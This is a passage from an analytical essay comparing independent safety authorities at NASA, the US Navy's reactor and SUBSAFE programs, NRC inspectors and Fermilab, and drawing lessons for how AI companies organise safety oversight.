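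New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for complying with their safety protocols. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the amended act, a developer's framework covers internal governance, but the company decides who does what. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. The short deadline could make a deputy valuable, though the law doesn't require one. If the only person who can tell a real incident from a false alarm has just resigned, the company may spend most of the 72 hours looking for someone else who can.

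## Independent technical authority in reactors, submarines and spaceflight

The US Navy and NASA go further than the laws that protect data protection officers and compliance heads. Each has a technical authority whose engineers can refuse to let a project depart from a safety requirement.

### One request for a waiver

Suppose a space agency requires every fuel valve on a crewed spacecraft to open and close 200 times in the cold without leaking. The supplier's test chamber broke down after 120 cycles. Repeating the test would take nine weeks, but the launch is in six. Omar, the project manager, wants to fly with the valves he has.

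In many organizations, Omar could decide this himself. A delay would certainly count against him, while a leak probably won't happen. Under a technical authority, he has to ask Ingrid, the engineer responsible for propulsion requirements. In a written request, he names the requirement, explains why the valves don't meet it and gives the evidence that they are safe anyway.

Ingrid works for the agency's chief engineer, who sets her pay and rates her work. She asks two valve specialists to examine the test data. They find that no valve of this type has ever leaked before its 150th cycle, and that the mission will use each one about 30 times. She can refuse the request, approve it or approve it with conditions. She approves it for this flight only, provided that technicians check every valve for leaks two days before launch.

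Omar still has to decide whether to launch, and he accepts responsibility for the remaining risk, but he can choose only among the options that Ingrid considers safe enough. If she had refused, he could not have flown with these valves, though he could have waited for the test, bought other valves or changed the design.

He can also appeal. His superior would raise the matter with Ingrid's, and if those two disagreed, it would go up level by level to the head of the agency, who can overrule her. Ingrid therefore does not have an absolute veto, but overruling her takes a senior person willing to sign the decision. NASA's rules for spaceflight projects also require that when a decision puts people's lives at risk, those people or their representative formally agree to take the risk.

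The record contains Omar's request, the test data, Ingrid's reasons, the condition she set, any dissent and the date the waiver expires. If Ingrid leaves, her successor can see why 120 cycles were enough for a mission that needed 30, and won't assume they are enough for one that needs 140. The engineer who set the alarm threshold at 30 harmful answers did not record why.

The expiry date matters because waivers tend to accumulate. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle had more than 4,000 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. More than 3,000 of them had waivers, and nobody had reviewed over a third of those waivers in ten years.

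### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, has had independent technical authority for longer than almost any other organization. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the office in the late 1940s and led it until 1982. That year, a presidential order formalized the structure he had created, and Congress later made it law.

The director serves an eight-year term and works for both the Navy and the Department of Energy, with direct access to the secretary of each. An admiral who wants a submarine back at sea before its reactor repairs are finished can't simply pressure the director, who also answers to the Secretary of Energy. Most officials who might apply such pressure also stay in their jobs for less than eight years. A director can still leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, after less than three years, to become the Navy's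 top officer.

Naval Reactors is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal. It also trains the operators and oversees maintenance, so few problems lack an owner. If its designers save money by putting a pipe where nobody can reach it, the same office has to deal with the leak 20 years later.

Naval Reactors is less independent than its reputation suggests, because the office that judges whether a reactor is safe also develops it. The European court's test in the X-FAB case, whether an officer reviews her own decisions, would probably count against this arrangement. Naval Reactors is, however, independent of the people who build the ships and send them to sea. Its example gives some support to combining research and safety under one executive, as OpenAI does, but only if that executive will still be in the job when the consequences appear and doesn't have to beat a competitor to market.

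By the program's own count, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) without a reactor accident. This is a very good record, but it isn't strong evidence that naval reactors are safer than American nuclear power plants. Those plants have had one partial meltdown of a large reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the same accident rate, naval reactors would still have about a 25% chance of running for 7,000 reactor-years without an accident.

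A comparison with the Soviet Navy is more favorable. It had several serious reactor accidents, including a loss of coolant on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during refueling in 1985, so submarine reactors aren't inherently safe. But the two navies also differed in reactor design, manufacturing quality and budget. Rickover also chose his officers unusually carefully and interviewed them himself. The record supports his program as a whole, but it can't show how much the eight-year term or the dual reporting line contributed.

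### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Within months, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in.

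SUBSAFE separates three jobs. Program managers control the cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the requirements and judges any departure from them, and safety and quality staff check that the work meets them. These staff require what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. For a welded joint, they need the inspection record showing who examined it and what they found, not just the welder's word that it is sound. The Navy doesn't certify a submarine without complete evidence.

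The program also tries to preserve institutional memory by revisiting the loss of the Thresher in its annual training, so that engineers born decades later understand why they must complete every form.

In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board, was not fully certified because the Navy had postponed the necessary work. Nobody has established why the Scorpion sank, so it is unclear whether that work would have saved it.

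Comparing 16 losses with none exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, because most of the 16 came before the end of the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost roughly ten more by now, so something certainly improved. But only the Thresher sank from the kind of failure SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. A battery fire destroyed another, and a surface ship rammed the third. The Navy also replaced its older diesel boats with nuclear submarines and learned a lot about building them.

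SUBSAFE doesn't cover navigation, so it could not have prevented the 2005 accident in which USS San Francisco ran into an underwater mountain at high speed and one sailor died. The submarine did surface and get home despite a badly damaged bow, as SUBSAFE is meant to ensure.

### Columbia and NASA's safety staff

A piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch in January 2003. Engineers wanted satellite images of the wing, but managers didn't pursue them. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned, and all seven astronauts died.

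The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam. The safety staff got much of their funding from the shuttle program they were supposed to check. The program's manager was responsible for cost and schedule but also had authority over technical requirements and waivers, so in the valve example, Omar would have ruled on his own request. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but the Board found them passive, and little beyond their title and presence would have made it easy for them to object.

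The Board looked at Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models and recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle. The authority would set technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

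The most important of these powers may be deciding what counts as an anomaly. Ingrid can rule on a waiver only if somebody requests one, and nobody will if managers classify falling foam as routine. OpenAI's advisory group has a similar power over doubtful cases.

NASA responded with the Independent Technical Authority. The agency's chief engineer appointed senior experts, called "technical warrant holders", who each controlled the requirements in one field and relied on "trusted agents" who worked on the projects. In 2006, under a new administrator, NASA moved most of the engineering authority to the engineering organizations at its centers. It later described three branches of technical authority, covering engineering, safety and crew health.

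The change moved the authority closer to the people who did the technical work and put it under center directors, who want their centers to win and complete projects. The authority was more independent than the shuttle's safety staff had been in 2003 but less independent than the Board recommended. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, so the new arrangement was tested on only a few years of shuttle flights.

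### When influence attracts good people

Before that change, NASA had asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find ways to tell whether the Independent Technical Authority was working. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the computer model they built for this. The model connects nine parts of the shuttle program, including launch rates, vehicle aging, safety budgets and staff experience.

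The most useful part of the model for a safety team is a feedback loop. Employees know which assignments are important and prestigious, so the best engineers want to join a technical authority that has influence. They make good decisions, which other engineers respect, and the authority gains more influence. The reverse also happens. If managers start to ignore the authority, its strongest members leave and weaker engineers apply. The authority then makes worse decisions, which gives managers a better reason to ignore it.

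A much simpler calculation shows why such a loop can be dangerous. Suppose an office's influence has a score from 0 to 100, and each year the score moves away from 50 by half its current distance:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + 0.5 × (x<sub>t</sub> − 50)

With these invented numbers, an office that starts at 52 reaches about 65 after five years, while one that starts at 48 falls to about 35. A visitor could hardly have told them apart in the first year. The example illustrates how a small early setback, such as losing one respected engineer or one public argument, could matter more than it first appears.

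Dulac and colleagues ran their model 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness declined a little after its first successes, because people began to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources to more urgent work, but then stabilized. In the other runs, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed.

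The collapse happened when some combination of resources, support and staff was insufficient. Workload could make it worse. When incidents increased, staff could at first investigate faster, but beyond some point they cut corners. Their investigations then led to weaker fixes, which produced more incidents. After an accident in the model, money for safety returned, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

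In the model, the number of incidents awaiting investigation gave earlier warning than the number of waivers, which rose only when risk was already climbing fast. Dulac and colleagues thought that one of the most promising signs was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best people. An AI company could monitor this in its safety team by tracking applications, turnover and the quality of new members. If eight of its most respected engineers applied to join the team last year and only one did this year, the directors should ask why before anything goes wrong.

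The model also exposed a weakness in NASA's design. The warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but the trusted agents who supplied their information still worked for the projects. In the valve example, Ingrid could be independent and still make a bad decision because a specialist who reports to Omar left out an awkward result.

These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. Varying those assumptions by 50% instead of 30% would probably have changed the three-quarters share, so that figure is not a forecast for NASA. NASA's engineering office partly funded the work. The agency replaced the arrangement too soon for anyone to compare the model's 83 simulated years with what happened. The loop is plausible and fits some of what safety staff say about status, but no one has measured its strength in a real organization.

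### How long an inspector should stay

Naval Reactors keeps its director in place for years, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian power plants, has worried about people staying too long. The "resident inspectors" it stations at each plant watch the work every day and usually live nearby, so they could become too friendly with the people they inspect. NRC rules discourage them from joining social activities with plant employees and require them to disclose existing relationships (NRC, 2022). The NRC also moves them to another post after a set number of years.

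The agency has repeatedly changed its time limit for resident inspectors. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, recounts that the program started with a three-year limit, raised it to five in 1981, dropped it in 1984 and returned to five in 1988. A seven-year limit followed. On September 16, 2025, the Commission approved a ten-year limit because it still had difficulty filling the posts, according to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*.

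When an inspector moves, the NRC loses knowledge of a particular plant. In 1983, Congress's audit office found that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a site. If it takes 18 months, an inspector is fully familiar with the plant for only half of a three-year tour, compared with 79% of a seven-year tour and 85% of a ten-year tour.

But few inspectors seem to stay anywhere near the limit. The table shows 2023 data from NRC's *Briefing on the Results of the Agency Action Review Meeting* (2024).

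| 2023 | Resident inspectors | Senior resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned or retired | 3 | 4 |
| Moved to another kind of job at the NRC | 4 | 8 |
| Won promotion | 11 | 1 |
| Transferred to a similar post | 3 | 5 |
| Turnover rate | 34% | 32% |
| Average time at current site | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

If tours are all about the same length, the average inspector is halfway through one, so the figures imply tours of roughly three years for residents and five for seniors. Many residents would leave about a year and a half after they had learned the plant. Raising the limit from seven years to ten can't directly affect inspectors who leave after three.

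The change could still help indirectly by attracting people who would otherwise never apply. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) supported it because having to move at least every seven years makes the posts harder to fill and keep filled. An inspector with a child starting school may turn down a job that will force the family to move before the child finishes. Staff made the same complaint in the NRC's survey.

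A single turnover rate can also mislead. The 39 changes in 2023 amount to about a third of the NRC's roughly 119 resident inspectors, and many plants lost an inspector who knew them. But only seven of those inspectors left the agency. That is about 6% of all resident inspectors, a little below the federal government's usual rate of 7% to 9%, as given in NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024).

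Promotion was the most common reason for residents to change jobs. It helps their careers, and some may have become the senior inspector at the same plant, in which case little site knowledge was lost. The agency wants more of these opportunities, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) directs its staff to keep developing career paths that value inspectors' experience and to report every year how many posts had turned over and how many qualified people had applied. Dulac and colleagues recommended similar measures.

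Vacancies may do more harm than short tours. The gap in site coverage rose from 4.7% in 2019 to 14.4% in 2023. Staffing has since improved. The NRC counted nine resident offices with less than 90% of their staff in 2024, and *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports seven in 2025. The ten-year limit came too late in 2025 to explain much of that improvement.

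There is little evidence that moving inspectors protects their objectivity. Callan thought the five-year policy had contributed to inspectors' objectivity, but gave no measurement. The NRC's *Benchmarking* reports that none of the other agencies its staff examined was concerned about objectivity in comparable posts. The Department of Energy doesn't limit how long the staff who oversee its facilities can stay at one site, and most stay for their entire careers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose inspectors have the job most similar to that of NRC inspectors, abandoned its limit in 2022. Both agencies still have trouble filling posts, so a longer limit may not solve the NRC's staffing problem.

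An agency's lack of concern doesn't prove that its inspectors are objective. The NRC could learn more by comparing what inspectors report in their second year at a plant with what they report in their seventh, and with what their replacements find soon after arriving. If replacements regularly discovered serious old problems that their predecessors had stopped mentioning, that would be a good argument for moving inspectors. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that newcomers also report things an experienced inspector knows are harmless.

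For now, the NRC relies on other safeguards, which its staff considered sufficient to detect any loss of objectivity from longer tours (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The same office had found that the NRC's guidance was inconsistent, because one document set a firm limit of seven years and another allowed exceptions. An inspector who stayed an eighth year under the second document could appear to have a conflict of interest under the first, even if her work was impeccable.

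Site knowledge is becoming more valuable because the NRC is changing what its resident inspectors do. It plans to keep two residents at each operating plant while reducing some inspections by visiting teams, and it has told its staff to train residents for areas that specialists from its regional offices used to inspect. A resident who leaves after three years will therefore take more knowledge with her, and her replacement will have more to learn.

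How rotation affects independence depends on where people go next. An NRC inspector usually moves to another plant or another job at the regulator, so she has no future boss at the plant to go easy on, unlike an internal auditor who expects to move into management.

### Fermilab moves its safety staff

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, made its safety staff formally more independent and may have made them less effective. The main account is *Preparing Fermilab to Carry Out the P5 Plan* (2024), by an anonymous group of current and former employees who call themselves whistleblowers. Giorgio Bellettini and William Barletta, physicists with long connections to the laboratory, wrote supportive forewords.

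Until 2016, according to *Preparing Fermilab to Carry Out the P5 Plan*, each of the laboratory's divisions had its own safety department, which reported to the head of the division. A researcher who wanted to move a radiation shield knew whom to ask. Managers in the central safety office thought that some departments weren't cooperating, so the laboratory transferred all the safety staff to the central office and relocated them away from their old divisions.

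According to the whistleblowers, researchers afterwards didn't know whom to contact, and even safety staff were sometimes unsure who was responsible for what. Some key people retired or found work elsewhere, and the department that handles radiation safety was almost always short-staffed. In a 2022 survey, about half of the respondents rated their satisfaction with the safety office as moderate or worse.

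This would be expected from the earlier count of working pairs, because the move separated safety officers from the researchers they worked with. A safety officer who no longer reports to the head of a division is freer to object to an experiment, but she may not hear about it until it is ready to run.

The account is one-sided, and its authors are angry with the laboratory's managers about many other things. The survey took place six years after the move, and without an earlier survey it can't show that satisfaction fell. Fermilab's director replied that some of the challenges described in the paper were inaccurate and that the contractor running the laboratory had been working on others for some time. The reply, as the whistleblowers quote it, doesn't address the 2016 move.

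The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, investigated a serious accident there in May 2023, when a construction worker fell 23 feet. According to the paper's summary, the investigators concluded that the accident was preventable and pointed to unclear responsibilities for the work and oversight failures at several levels of management. These findings fit the whistleblowers' complaint about confusion, but the paper lists no finding that the centralization was to blame. The worker was a contractor on a large construction project, where responsibilities can easily become unclear for other reasons.

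The whistleblowers suggest restoring the old arrangement as one possibility, but they accept that another large move could make some problems worse, and they report that safety officers had recently become better integrated into the divisions. Their alternative is a central office that assigns its experts to particular divisions, with every manager accountable for safety. An AI company could similarly combine central and embedded safety staff.

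### What AI companies lack

David Robinson wanted OpenAI to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant. An AI company could quickly copy a waiver form from the Navy, but not the conditions the form needs to work.

The Navy buys and operates its own submarines, so it pays for the safety work and suffers directly if the work is bad. If a reactor needs another three months of tests, the Navy gets its submarine late, but no other supplier takes the order. An AI company that waits three months may lose customers to a competitor's model. Governments buy AI too, but they are a small part of a market with more than a billion users, most of whom can't judge how carefully a company tested its model.

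Strict safety is still possible under competition. Rickover built his program during an arms race with the Soviet Union and had strong reason to hurry, but he also had a buyer who would accept the cost of his standards. A regulator could give AI companies something similar by imposing the same requirement on all of them, since a delay is less expensive if competitors face it too.

AI technology is also much less stable. The Navy has used pressurized-water reactors since the 1950s, so an engineer can draw on decades of failures when deciding how thick a pipe must be. Ingrid could judge the valve because the agency had written down a limit of 200 cycles and knew roughly when valves start to leak. For many dangerous abilities of AI models, nobody knows what the equivalent limit should be, and last year's threshold may be useless for this year's model.

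A technical authority needs requirements before it can refuse to waive them. Anthropic's original policy was closer to the Navy's approach in this respect than the 2026 version, which leaves more to the officer's judgment. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that conclusions drawn from organizations that run hazardous technology with few accidents have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

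AI companies can still write firm requirements for the parts of their work that change slowly. Without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is, a company can require that two people can interpret every test, that monitoring stays on during an experiment, or that the safety team gets access 21 days before a release. A head of product who wanted to release after giving the team only ten days would have to ask for a waiver, and the company would have a record of who granted it and when it expires.

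Long careers may be the hardest condition for AI companies to reproduce. An engineer can spend 30 years in naval propulsion, with senior posts to aim for and colleagues who will remember whether she was right. OpenAI's heads of preparedness each lasted less than a year, and a talented safety researcher can move to another company for more money or a better role. An eight-year term would look strange in a company only about a decade old, but a three-year term would not. If ending it early required the board's consent, the head of safety would at least have a good chance of still being there when the waivers she signed expired.

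AI companies do have some advantages over the Navy. They can copy a model and test it in a thousand versions of a situation overnight, while the Navy can't repeatedly sink submarines to find out which pipe fails. They can often withdraw a faulty model within hours, although this doesn't help if someone has already used it to do serious damage, or if the company has published it for anyone to download. Easy testing also helps a technical authority approve work quickly, which could win it the support that the model of NASA suggests it needs.
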